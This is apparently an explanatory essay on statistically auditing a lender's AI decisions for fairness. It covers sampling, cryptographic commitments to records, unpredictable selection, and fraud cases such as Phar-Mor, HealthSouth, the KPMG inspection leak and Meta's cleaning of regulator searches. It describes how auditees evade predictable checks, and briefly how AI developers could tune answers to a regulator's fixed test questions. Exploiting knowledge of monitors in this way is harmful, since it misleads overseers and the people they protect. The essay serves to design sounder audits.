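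This calculation assumes that the missing applicants are as likely to appear on the outside list as everyone else in group B, which can easily be false. If the lender contacts the credit bureau only once an application is complete, and the 125 missing applications were all incomplete, none of those applicants will be on the bureau's list. The auditor will then find all 25 names it checks, and would find all 250 if it checked that many. If the missing applicants are half as likely as the others to be on the list, the chance that the 25 names include at least one of them falls to about 82%.

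A list of people who complained to a consumer group has the opposite bias. It will contain many refused applicants, so it is a good place to look for missing refusals, but the share of its names missing from the population can't be projected to all applicants. The auditor should also ask whether the lender helped make the outside list, and use more than one source where possible.

Small omissions are harder to catch, and even a small one can be enough to pass the audit. If the lender's true ratio were 0.78, leaving out 25 refused applicants from group B would raise it to 0.80. An auditor who traced 25 people would discover the omission only about 47% of the time. The auditor therefore has to decide how small an omission it needs to detect before choosing how many names to trace.

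An applicant who seems to be missing may have applied under another name or withdrawn before the lender reached a decision, so the lender should have a chance to explain the absence with documents. If the auditor still can't resolve a case, the auditor should not drop it and pick another name. GAO tells auditors to count an item as an error if they can apply neither the planned test nor a suitable alternative.

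For some systems no outside list exists. An auditor with permission could then submit its own applications during the period and later check that they appear in the lender's records. These applications must resemble those most likely to go missing. For example, applications that the lender approves would be a poor test for missing refusals. The test also fails if the lender can recognise the auditor's applications and take special care of them.

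### Fixing the list before the draw

Tracing and random selection both depend on the list staying the same after the lender learns which records the auditor wants. A commitment makes any later change detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one refusal to an approval gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint if the hash function is sound.

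The procedure has four steps:

1. The lender exports the list under the agreed definition and numbers the rows.
2. It calculates the fingerprint and publishes it, while keeping the records private.
3. Only then does someone generate the random numbers that select the rows.
4. The lender hands over the selected records, and the auditor checks them against the fingerprint.

With a single fingerprint of the whole file, the auditor would need the whole file for the last step. A common solution is a Merkle tree. The lender calculates a fingerprint for each row, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint remains, which it publishes. It can then prove that a particular row was on a list of about 2,000 rows by supplying 11 other fingerprints. Before calculating the fingerprints, the lender should add a secret random string to each row. Otherwise, someone could guess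 the contents of a short record and check the guess against its fingerprint.

The second and third steps must happen in that order. If the random numbers came first, the lender would know which 200 rows the auditor would read and could alter them before calculating the fingerprint, and the altered file would still pass the check. The auditor should also accept only one fingerprint for each audit, so that the lender cannot commit to several versions of the list and choose among them later.

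These checks don't reveal records that the lender left out beforehand. If the lender commits to the incomplete list of 1,875 rows, the fingerprint will match, the random draw will be fair, and the auditor will still get a ratio of about 0.80. More elaborate cryptography can prove that the lender calculated its ratio correctly from the committed rows without revealing them, but it would also confirm 0.80.

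A commitment makes tracing more reliable, provided the lender publishes the fingerprint before it learns which 25 people the auditor will look for. Otherwise, the lender could add a missing applicant when the auditor asked about that person and claim that the record had always been there. Once the fingerprint is published, the lender can still produce the record, but it can't show that the record was on the original list.

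The earlier the lender commits, the less opportunity it has to remove inconvenient records. If it publishes a fingerprint of each day's decisions that evening, it can't quietly delete refusals six months later, when it has seen the ratio and knows an audit is coming. It could still leave out a refusal on the day itself, but this would be riskier if it had to give every applicant a receipt for checking that their application is on the committed list. An applicant who found theirs missing could take the receipt to the auditor as evidence.

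## Drawing the sample and deciding how large it must be

Once the list of 2,000 decisions is fixed, the auditor has to decide how many to examine and how to select them. AS 2315, the US sampling standard, covers sampling from the purpose of the test to the conclusion, and most of its steps also apply to the lender's records.

The amendment due on 15 December 2026 changes only the standard's paragraph on nonsampling risk, so the rules on sample size, selection and projection are the same in both versions. The amendment is part of a package, postponed by the PCAOB, that centers on QC 1000, a standard on audit firms' own quality control. Prickett (2026) reports in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes into force* that regulators approved further changes to QC 1000 in November without moving the date.

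### What the auditor decides first

The auditor starts with the objective, which determines what counts as an error. If the objective is to check whether the lender's log is accurate, an error is a row that disagrees with the letter or loan agreement behind it, and the population is all 2,000 rows. Auditors call this attribute sampling because each row either has the attribute or lacks it.

The tolerable rate is the highest error rate in the population that the auditor will accept. When auditors test a company's internal controls, the PCAOB suggests 5% or less if they rely heavily on the sample, and perhaps 10% or more if other tests support it. For this lender, even 5% is too lenient. If the log showed 60 refused applicants from group B as approved, the group's recorded approvals would rise from 420 to 480 and the disparate impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80. Those 60 rows are 3% of the log.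 A fairness auditor should therefore work out what error rate would change the verdict and set the tolerable rate below it.

The auditor also chooses how much risk of a false pass to accept. The board mentions 5% to 10% for tests of controls.

### The zero-error rule

Suppose 5% of the rows are wrong. A row picked at random is right with probability 0.95, so *n* random rows are all right with probability 0.95^*n*. The auditor wants a log this bad to pass less than 5% of the time:

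0.95^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The auditor therefore needs 59 rows. If all 59 are right, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. For other tolerable rates, the sample size at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the rate. The lender's tolerable rate of 3% requires 99 rows.

The auditor can also sample only the records where harmful errors would have to be, which here are group B's recorded approvals. In the falsified log, 60 of these 480 approvals (12.5%) are false, so checking 23 of the 480 at random is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one false approval.

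The PCAOB's example uses 60 items and a tolerable error rate of 5%. If the sample has no errors, the auditor may accept the population. If it has two or more, the risk of accepting the population may be too high. A population with a 5% error rate produces no errors in 60 items about 4.6% of the time, but two or fewer about 42% of the time. The example doesn't cover a sample with exactly one error. The same population produces one or fewer errors about 19% of the time, which most auditors would find too risky.

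The formula assumes that the auditor could pick the same row twice. In practice auditors don't, and each correct row they remove leaves the errors slightly more concentrated among the rest. If *K* of *N* rows are wrong, the chance that *n* different rows are all right is:

(*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

With *K* at 5% of the rows, the auditor needs these samples for 95% confidence:

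| Rows in the population | Rows to check, if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 100 | 45 |
| 200 | 51 |
| 2,000 | 58 |
| 20,000 | 59 |

The required sample size stops growing at 59 as the number of decisions increases, so a sample of 59 from ten million decisions isn't too small for this purpose if it is drawn at random.

The "95% confidence" in the calculation above describes only how often a bad log would pass. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) explains the term as a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated, but the calculation doesn't support that stronger claim. If nine in ten lenders kept logs with 5% errors and the rest kept perfect ones, about 30% of the logs that passed would still be bad.

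### Smaller samples when there is other evidence

Auditors often check far fewer than 59 items. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts of six large firms. For tests of controls, the firms' stated inputs led to samples of 22 to 59 items. The sample of 22 comes from a 10% tolerable rate and 90% confidence.

Auditors can also accept more risk from the sample if other work would catch the same error. The PCAOB illustrates this with a formula:

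sampling risk = overall risk / (inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests miss the error)

Inherent risk is how prone the account is to error before any checks, and control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss an error. With an overall risk of 5%, inherent risk of 100%, control risk of 50% and a 30% chance that other tests miss the error, the sample may carry a 33% risk of missing it. At a 5% tolerable rate, the auditor would then need 22 clean records instead of 59. The board warns that the formula leaves out some factors.

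The FRC found that audit teams seldom justified those percentages. Some overestimated what their other work had established and so checked too few items. An example in the review shows how this could happen. A team needs 90% confidence, gets 60% from testing controls and makes up the remaining 30% by sampling. But if the two tests are independent, both miss an error 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7), so the combined confidence is only 72%. Under the PCAOB's formula, the sample alone would have to provide 75%. At a 5% tolerable rate, 30% confidence requires 7 records and 75% requires 28.

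An AI developer may likewise argue that its internal monitoring justifies a light audit. The auditor should test that monitoring before accepting a smaller sample.

### Sampling by value

In accounting, a wrong invoice for £500,000 matters more than a wrong one for £50. Monetary-unit sampling accounts for this by selecting individual pounds rather than whole invoices. The auditor adds up the invoices in order, picks pounds at random from the total and examines the invoices that contain them. An invoice for £50,000 is therefore about 50 times as likely to be picked as one for £1,000. Of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed, four emphasised statistical methods for testing account balances, and monetary-unit sampling was the dominant method.

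The zero-error rule works for pounds as well. The FRC entered the same £31.5 million balance into seven firms' tools, with £1.2 million as the largest acceptable misstatement. No invoice can be overstated by more than its recorded value, so a £1.2 million overstatement must come from invoices that make up at least 3.8% of the recorded pounds. The rule then requires 78 picks at 95% confidence, and the firms' tools gave 71 to 79.

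The method is weak at finding understated items. If a £50,000 sale appears in the books at £1,000, an auditor making 78 picks from £31.5 million has about a 0.25% chance of selecting it, against 12% if the company had recorded it correctly. The auditor cannot select a sale that is missing from the books.

This makes monetary-unit sampling a poor choice for most fairness audits. If the auditor weighted the lender's applications by the amount lent, refused applications would never be selected, because their weight would be zero. Each applicant counts once in the disparate impact ratio, so applicants within a group should normally have the same chance of selection.

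### From the sample to the population

When auditors find errors in a sample, they have to project them to the population. The two common methods can give quite different answers. In the PCAOB's example of 50 items sampled from 1,000, the error averages $60 per item, which projects to $60,000. If those 50 items were worth $80,000 out of a total of $1 million, the same error would be 3.75% of the sampled value, which projects to $37,500. One firm in the survey calculates both projections and uses the larger.

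The auditor then compares the projected misstatement with the tolerable amount, leaving room for sampling risk. In another of the board's examples, the tolerable amount is $50,000. A projection of $10,000 is reassuring, but one close to $50,000 is not.

Auditors are sometimes tempted to call an error a one-off and leave it out of the projection. One of the six firms forbids this. At another, teams do it in fewer than half of cases and need not consult anyone outside the engagement. In the lender's case, one wrong row in a sample of 59 projects to about 34 wrong rows in the whole log. If the lender blames a trainee for the error, the auditor should not drop the projection without first finding out how many other rows the trainee entered.

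### Measuring a gap between two groups

An accurate log can still record unfair decisions. To estimate the demographic parity gap from a sample, the auditor compares two approval rates, and both are uncertain. If *p* is a group's approval rate and *n* the number sampled from it, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about:

1.96 × √( *p*A(1 − *p*A)/*n*A + *p*B(1 − *p*B)/*n*B )

The margin is widest when approval rates are near 50%, as in this table:

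| Sampled from group A | Sampled from group B | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 9.8 |
| 360 | 40 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 15.5 |
| 360 | 80 | 12.1 |
| 800 | 800 | 4.9 |

The first two rows both describe 400 people, but the margin is much wider in the row with only 40 from group B. Each group contributes its own term under the square root, and the term for 40 people is nine times as large as the term for 360. Adding almost 10,000 people to group A barely narrows the margin, while adding 40 to group B cuts it by a quarter. So readers can learn little about precision from a developer's report of "10,000 cases tested" unless they also know the size of the smallest group.

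An auditor who draws from the whole list will get few people from a small group. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants, the auditor would have to open about 2,000 files to get 200 from that group. Drawing from each group separately is better. The PCAOB similarly lets auditors divide a population into groups of similar items and project each group's results separately.

Even 200 people from each group may be too few to show that the ratio between the groups' rates is below 0.8. If the sample matched the lender's true rates of 60% and 42%, the gap would be 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. That is good evidence of a gap, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be roughly 0.57 to 0.85, which includes values above 0.8.

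The opposite mistake, treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no gap, is more tempting for a developer. Suppose another sample shows 180 approvals among 360 people in group A and 16 among 40 in group B. The approval rates are 50% and 40%, but the difference is not statistically significant because its 95% range runs from −6 to +26 points. The developer might truthfully report that the audit found no significant gap, but the data fit a gap of 20 points as well as they fit none. If the real gap were 10 points, samples of this size would miss it about three times in four. To detect it 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 385 people from each group.

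### Who has to prove what

When a sample is too small to show whether a system complies, the auditor's conclusion depends on the starting presumption. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis of a statistical test, its starting assumption, to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the evidence has to show otherwise, so the developer does best by releasing very little. They argue that New York's hiring law creates this incentive if auditors read it as presuming compliance, because it doesn't set a period that the data must cover. They also point out that a test can reject its null hypothesis but can't confirm it. If a fair tool is presumed fair, no amount of data will produce the "statistically significant" audit that the city's rule asks for.

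Accounting already uses the stricter presumption. Under the zero-error rule, the auditor assumes that 5% or more of the rows are wrong until the sample shows otherwise. A fairness auditor can do the same by choosing a tolerable gap, say 10 points, and passing the system only if the whole 95% range lies within it. With 360 people from one group and 40 from the other, and approval rates near 50%, the margin is 16 points, so the lender can't pass even if the sampled rates are identical. With 800 from each group, it passes if the observed gap is below about 5 points. Withholding records therefore makes it harder for the lender to pass, because a smaller sample has a wider margin.

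The drawback is that a fair lender with only 40 applicants in group B could never prove it is fair from those 40 alone, and small developers would often be in that position. Cen and Alur accept that the right presumption may vary with the context. An auditor who wants to avoid failing a developer unfairly can report the range without a verdict.

Reversing the burden also does not prevent curation. It gives the lender a reason to supply more records, but the lender could still choose 800 flattering ones from each group.

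### Random, systematic and haphazard selection

All these margins assume random selection. The auditor numbers the rows and selects the sample with a random number generator, which takes seconds in a spreadsheet.

Systematic selection starts at a random row and then takes rows at a fixed interval, such as every twentieth. The PCAOB counts this as a random-based method. The sample can be unrepresentative if the list has a pattern. If ten loan officers receive applications in rotation, every twentieth application goes to the same officer, and the auditor learns nothing about the other nine. Using several random starting points reduces this risk, and shuffling the list first removes it.

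In haphazard selection, the auditor picks rows by eye and tries not to favour any. Auditing standards still allow it, although US and UK rules don't count it as statistical sampling. The FRC says it was most useful when companies couldn't supply their lists electronically, and that it may still suit a stock count, where the auditor picks items off the shelves. In several audits, teams wrote "Random" in their paperwork when they had selected haphazardly. After the review, all seven firms agreed to consider naming random selection as the preferred method.

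Some firms use larger samples to make up for haphazard selection, and some experts had recommended up to twice the normal size. Hall, Herron and colleagues tested this remedy in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population characteristics*. They asked 142 people to pick items from two populations. According to their account in the Journal of Accountancy, the participants were accounting students, who chose from stock in bins and from payment vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced their choices, and larger samples did not materially change the mix. Experienced auditors may pick differently from students, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a larger haphazard sample to be more representative.

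Firms' policies don't fully reflect this. In Christensen and colleagues' survey, five of the six firms allowed haphazard selection for tests of controls, and only one of those five said it required a larger sample in that case. An auditor who has the lender's log in a spreadsheet has no good reason to pick rows by eye.

### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Reading loan files is slow, so auditors would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but this is risky with a fixed-size test. Suppose an auditor checks 59 rows, finds errors, and decides to pass the log if a second batch of 59 is clean. A log with 5% errors then passes about 9.5% of the time, compared with less than 5% under the original rule. Two firms in the survey let auditors double the sample after an error, if expanding the test seems worthwhile, and accept the control if they find no more errors.

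*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends a technique from election audits to financial audits. The auditor draws one transaction at a time, examines it and updates a range for the share of money misstated, stopping once the range is narrow enough. The chance that the range excludes the true share at any point in the audit stays below a limit set in advance, such as 5%.

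The guarantee comes from imaginary betting. For every possible value *m* of the misstated share, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that *m* is wrong:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + *λ*(*Z* − *μ*)]

Here *Z* is the misstatement just found, as a share of the total value and divided by the probability of picking that record. *μ* is the misstatement that would remain to be found if *m* were true, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the record. If *m* is true, *Z* equals *μ* on average, so no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. When a gambler reaches $20, the auditor rules out that gambler's value of *m*. The remaining values form the range.

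A simplified version for the lender's log shows how this relates to the zero-error rule. If the hypothesis is that 5% of the rows are wrong, a gambler who stakes everything on each row being right multiplies the money by 1/0.95 each time and reaches $20 after 59 correct rows, but loses everything at the first wrong row. A gambler who stakes half each time needs 116 correct rows if there are no errors, but can meet one wrong row and still reach $20 after 143 correct ones.

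In the financial version, the auditor picks each record with probability proportional to its recorded value. Like monetary-unit sampling, this method is designed for overstatements, because it assumes that no error exceeds the recorded value. In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, it gave narrower ranges than picking records with equal probability, especially when a few transactions were much larger than the rest. The lender's decisions all carry the same weight, so this advantage disappears.

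AI predictions can save work in either case. An auditor might have a model that scores each of the lender's refusals by how likely a human reader is to find it unjustified. If the scores are known to be accurate within a stated margin, the auditor can use them to sample suspicious files more often and correct for this in the estimate. In the simulations, predictions within 10% of the truth made the audit shorter.

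Usually nobody knows how accurate the model's scores are on a new company's records. Choosing files by score then works badly, because the auditor has to allow for the worst possible inaccuracy, which makes the ranges very wide. Shekhar and colleagues suggest choosing the files without the scores and using the scores only to adjust the estimate. After each draw, the method calculates the difference between the file's score and the average score expected from that draw. These differences average out to zero however accurate the scores are, so adding them doesn't bias the estimate. If the scores closely predict the true values, the adjustment removes much of the chance variation and the auditor can stop sooner. If they don't, the method adjusts to give them little weight.

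To compare unjustified refusals in the two groups, the auditor could run the procedure once for each group and allow a 2.5% risk in each, which keeps the total risk at 5%. The lender could even supply the scores, as long as it fixed them before the draw. Misleading scores might slow the audit, but the guarantee would still hold because the auditor picks the files by chance and reads them.

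## Keeping the developer from predicting the selection

A random draw protects the auditor only if the auditee doesn't learn the result while it can still act on it. Suppose a lender has 100 branches and ten of them hide refusals. An auditor who visits five branches at random will include at least one of the ten about 42% of the time:

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.42

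If the lender knows the five branches beforehand, it can do its hiding in the other 95, and the chance falls to zero. Knowing some of the branches also helps the lender. An auditor might always visit the three largest branches, for example, and pick only the other two at random:

| Branches the lender can predict | Chance of visiting a branch that hides refusals |
|---|---|
| None of the five | 42% |
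| Three of the five | 20% |
| Four of the five | 10% |
| All five | 0% |

If the lender knows that the auditor never visits branches below a certain size, it can hide the refusals there. It can do this without a list of planned visits, even if the auditor chooses randomly among the larger branches.

### Phar-Mor and the stores nobody would count

Phar-Mor was an American discount drugstore chain that lost money from the late 1980s. Its president, Michael Monus, and its finance chief, Patrick Finn, kept the real losses in a separate set of accounts. By June 1990 these losses had reached $38.5 million, according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. Michael I. Monus* (1997), the appeals ruling in Monus's criminal case. To hide the losses from the auditors, they added $200,000 to the recorded inventory of each store they knew the auditors would not visit. A year later the hidden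 losses were $148 million.

Phar-Mor's audit firm, Coopers & Lybrand, sent staff to watch the stock being counted. The television documentary *How to Steal $500 Million* (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994) reports that Coopers checked four of 129 stores and that Phar-Mor found out which ones months in advance. Coopers had won the work with a very low bid and wanted to limit its costs. *Ghost Goods* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) reports that executives fully stocked the four stores and put the false stock in all the others. It gives the total as 300 stores, about the chain's size when the fraud ended.

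If only four of 129 stores had honest records, four stores picked at random would be exactly those four about once in 11 million tries. So even a tiny sample could have exposed the fraud if Phar-Mor hadn't known which stores the auditors would visit, provided the auditors noticed $200,000 of missing stock when they arrived.

The sample never exposed the fraud. Finn went to the US Attorney in Cleveland in July 1992. The Journal of Accountancy traces the discovery to a travel agent who received a $75,000 Phar-Mor cheque for the expenses of Monus's basketball league and showed it to an investor. Both accounts could be true, since the investor may have made inquiries before Finn went to the US Attorney.

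A lawyer for Coopers told Gilmore and colleagues that an accountant is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound". A civil jury found that Coopers had been reckless and would have discovered the fraud by following auditing standards. In *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand* (1996), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania upheld most of the verdict, including that finding. He called the evidence on the state-law fraud claims "an exceedingly close question". The jury's finding concerns the audits as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the advance notice contributed to the failure.

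Even if the selection is secret before the visit, staff can learn it during the count. *Ghost Goods* also describes company staff who follow the auditor, note which items the auditor counts, and later add false stock to the rest. To prevent this, the auditor needs a copy of all the count sheets before the staff can learn which items the auditor has tested.

### HealthSouth and the entries too small to question

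HealthSouth ran more than 1,800 clinics and other medical facilities. In its 2003 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleged that the company had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. To balance the books, accounting staff added nonexistent equipment and other assets to the records of individual facilities. By the third quarter of 2002, these false assets came to about $800 million, or a tenth of the company's reported assets.

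According to the SEC's complaint, the staff knew that the outside auditors questioned additions at a facility only if they exceeded a certain dollar amount, and kept the false ones below it. The complaint doesn't give the amount. The staff also varied the figures between facilities, because identical increases would have looked suspicious. Spread across 1,800 facilities, $800 million is about $440,000 each. The Department of Justice described thousands of false entries involving more than 1,000 facilities.

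A size threshold works well against honest mistakes, since the large ones matter most, but someone who knows the threshold can keep every false entry below it. The auditor should check all the large entries and also a random sample of the small ones. If one in ten of the small entries were false, a random sample of 25 would include at least one false entry about 93% of the time.

The auditor would still have to recognise the false entry. According to the SEC, when HealthSouth's auditors did question one addition during the 2000 audit, the staff altered an invoice from another facility to support it. To catch this, the auditors could have gone to look for the equipment or asked the supplier where it had been delivered.

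Diana Henze, a finance employee, testified at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that she had reported suspicious entries to the compliance department in 1999 and explained how to find them. Kelly Cullison, who handled the complaint, could choose which entries to look at and found large amounts, but this was little use because she had no access to the documents behind them. Her supervisor later told her that the case was closed.

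The fraud came to light after the company's last finance chief agreed to wear a wire for the FBI, according to CFO magazine's summary of testimony from 15 executives. A jury acquitted the founder, Richard Scrushy, of all criminal charges, Accounting Today reported in *SEC Poised to File Civil Charges Against Scrushy*.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

The PCAOB inspects a selection of the audits done by each large audit firm, including KPMG, and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, and KPMG wanted better results.

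KPMG admitted the following facts, which the SEC set out in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect it for the PCAOB. He brought the confidential list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. By then KPMG had locked the files of all but two of those audits, and nobody appears to have changed any. The firm still used the list to warn some partners in charge of the audits so they could prepare better answers for the inspectors.

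In March 2016 a PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, read 13 names from the new list over the phone to a former colleague at KPMG. KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits, but this time the files were still open because auditing standards allowed 45 days after a report to assemble the final paperwork. Senior staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and proposed revisions. One of the staff told colleagues that the work was part of routine monitoring of all 35 bank audits.

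The 2016 inspections then produced no criticism of how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had long been a weak point. The PCAOB also praised the quality of two of the revised audits. After the leak came to light, it inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the allowance work in six of them.

If the true deficiency rate was 60%, all seven audits would pass by luck about 0.2% of the time. The comparison is unusually direct evidence of what advance notice can do, because the same inspectors looked for the same fault in the same year. It is not a controlled experiment, however, since the replacement banks may have differed from the original ones.

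Wada leaked another list in early 2017, while the listed audits were still under way. Sweet warned one partner, who then suspected a leak. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which informed the PCAOB before anyone could change the papers. An SEC official described the scheme as "literally stealing the exam" in the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

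KPMG had a stolen list in both 2015 and 2016, but it revised papers only in the year when the files were still open. Locking records early therefore gives some protection even if the selection leaks. KPMG now locks its files within two business days of a report. Locking doesn't prevent coaching, and it comes too late if the auditee knows the selection before doing the work.

KPMG also hired a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose in 2016, and Sweet supplied the board's confidential selection criteria. If a selection follows fixed criteria, an auditee can predict it without seeing the list of selected items. Auditors can still give risky records a higher chance of selection, but every other record needs some chance too.

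### Air monitors and searches for scam adverts

An auditee doesn't need a leak when the schedule is public. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors measure fine particles only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite measurements to show that the air around the monitors was dirtier on the days when they were off than on the days when they were running.

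The average difference was under 2%, but it was larger when a city was at higher risk of breaking the federal limit. A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn, so weekend traffic can't explain the gap. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments contributed to the gap. The satellite data can't show which polluters cut back or whether any meant to mislead.

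In December 2025 Reuters reported a case in which Meta predicted what its regulators would look at. Meta runs a public library of the adverts on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents seen by Reuters, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well the company was dealing with scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam adverts, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

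Within months the searches turned up fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. Japan did not introduce the compulsory identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for", and set the library to recheck every advert that appeared in a new search.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said that adverts removed from the library also disappear from Meta's platforms, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

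The deletions removed real scams, so they did more good than Phar-Mor's stocking of four stores. But the searches were no longer a fair test of the whole platform, because Meta had cleaned up the results it expected regulators to see. If 1,000 of 10,000 scam adverts contained the expected keywords and Meta deleted those 1,000, a regulator searching for those keywords would find none, though 9,000 scam adverts remained. Regulators could have used new keywords each time, or drawn adverts at random from the whole library.

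AI developers can do the same with published test questions. If a regulator always checks a chatbot with the same 200 questions, the developer can correct those 200 answers, and the score will no longer measure how well the chatbot answers other questions.

### When cheating stops paying

An auditor can estimate how often it needs to check by treating the audit as a game between two players. Say the lender gains $1 million by hiding refusals if nobody finds out. If the auditor finds out, the lender loses that gain and pays a $4 million penalty. With *p* as the chance of detection, cheating stops paying on average when:

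(1 − *p*) × gain = *p* × penalty, so *p* = gain / (gain + penalty)

Here that is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Visiting five of the 100 branches at random gives a 42% chance of finding at least one of the ten bad ones, so a penalty of about 1.4 times the gain is enough to deter this lender. If the lender hides everything in one branch, the chance falls to 5% and the penalty has to be 19 times the gain. If the lender can predict the visits, no penalty is large enough.

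A lender that concentrates the fraud in one branch has to hide as much there as it would have hidden across ten. That branch's figures will look odd, and an auditor who checks unusual branches as well as random ones may notice.

The formula treats the auditor's behaviour as given, but auditors also have costs. John Fellingham and Paul Newman modelled both sides in *Strategic Considerations in Auditing* (1985). In their model, the client decides how much effort to put into avoiding errors, and the auditor decides whether to extend its tests. The error rate therefore depends on what the client expects the auditor to do, whereas the usual sampling calculations treat it as fixed before the auditor arrives. Often neither side has a single best choice in the model, so both randomise.

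In the lender example, suppose a thorough check costs the auditor $20,000, and missing a fraud costs it $400,000 in damages and lost business. The check is worth its cost only if the chance of fraud is above 5%. If the auditor always checked, the lender would stop cheating and the checks would look like a waste of money. If the auditor then stopped checking, the lender would start cheating again. The only stable outcome is that the auditor checks 20% of the time and the lender cheats 5% of the time.

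A higher penalty doesn't reduce cheating in this version. If the penalty rises to $9 million, the auditor needs to check only 10% of the time to deter the lender. The auditor then cuts back to that rate, and the lender still cheats 5% of the time. To stop the cheating, someone has to hold the auditor to a rate above the break-even point, even when it keeps finding nothing. This is a good reason for a regulator to set a minimum number of checks rather than leave it to an auditor who bid low for the work, as Coopers did.

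The accounting cases also cast doubt on some of the game's other assumptions:

- **An inspection always finds the fraud.** The altered invoice at HealthSouth suggests otherwise. If a check exposes only half the frauds it touches, the auditor has to check twice as often, or 40% of the time in this example.
- **The auditee can stop at no cost.** By the end of their first year, Finn and Monus feared losing their jobs if anyone found out, according to Finn's testimony. With a 20% chance of detection, carrying on costs the lender $0.8 million on average, while confessing costs the full $4 million. A much lower penalty for those who come forward would make stopping more attractive.
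- **Only the auditor can detect the fraud.** In all three accounting cases, people inside the organisation helped expose it. But Phar-Mor's fraud lasted more than three years before Finn came forward. Famous frauds may also give a skewed picture, since those that a routine sample catches early seldom become famous.

The game also assumes that the lender weighs gains and penalties calmly. Finn told Gilmore and colleagues that Monus had asked for time to fix the problem, and neither man seems to have planned a fraud of hundreds of millions of dollars. Deterrence is probably most effective before the first false entry, when a person still has little to lose by being honest.

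### What auditing standards require

Financial auditors must avoid being fully predictable. In the US, the requirement is in AS 2301, the PCAOB's standard on responding to risks, which tells auditors to include an element of unpredictability in their choice of procedures from year to year. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, its standard on fraud, warns that procedures that work against errors may not work against fraud. It gives examples of how auditors might respond to a risk of fraud:

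- observing stock counts on unexpected dates or at unexpected places
- counting cash without notice
- having all locations count their stock on the same date, so that nobody can move goods from one to another
- keeping copies of the count records, so that nobody can alter them afterwards

The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, also requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability in the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. The revised version keeps this requirement and applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

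The requirement for "an element" of unpredictability is easy to meet. Neither standard sets a minimum number of surprise visits or requires random selection, so an auditor could comply by changing only one test a year. If Coopers had made just one of its four store visits a surprise, that visit alone would have had a 97% chance of reaching a store with false stock, assuming 125 of the 129 stores had it. A modest requirement can therefore be enough when fraud is widespread, but the auditor needs many more unpredictable checks when it is limited to a handful of places.

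### Practical measures and what they cost

The Journal of Accountancy lists ways for auditors to be less predictable, including random samples, unannounced visits, changed dates, new techniques each year, and tests of small or low-profile accounts. Most of them suit an audit of AI decisions. The auditor could pull the lender's log without notice and include small branches and rarely used loan products. It could also submit test applications that differ from last year's.

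Site visits are expensive. To raise the chance of finding at least one of ten bad branches from 42% to 95%, the auditor would have to visit 25 of the 100 branches instead of five. Surprise visits also waste time when the right person is away or the files are in storage. A simultaneous count needs staff at every location on the same day.

Surprise is much easier with electronic records. An auditor with permanent read access can select rows at any hour without travelling, and all 100 branches can freeze their logs at midnight. The journal also suggests that auditors, with the client's permission, install their own software to capture and encrypt key data for later analysis. At the lender, such software could copy each decision as the model makes it, before anyone can leave it out. The lender would reasonably want to test the software first, because it would handle customers' financial details.

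The auditor should also consider how quickly the auditee could change the evidence. Filling a shop with stock might take days, so a day's notice may be harmless, but altering a database can take minutes, so even an hour's notice is too long unless the lender has already published a fingerprint of the log so that later changes would show. If staff need to prepare for a visit, the contract can specify a three-month window without naming the day.

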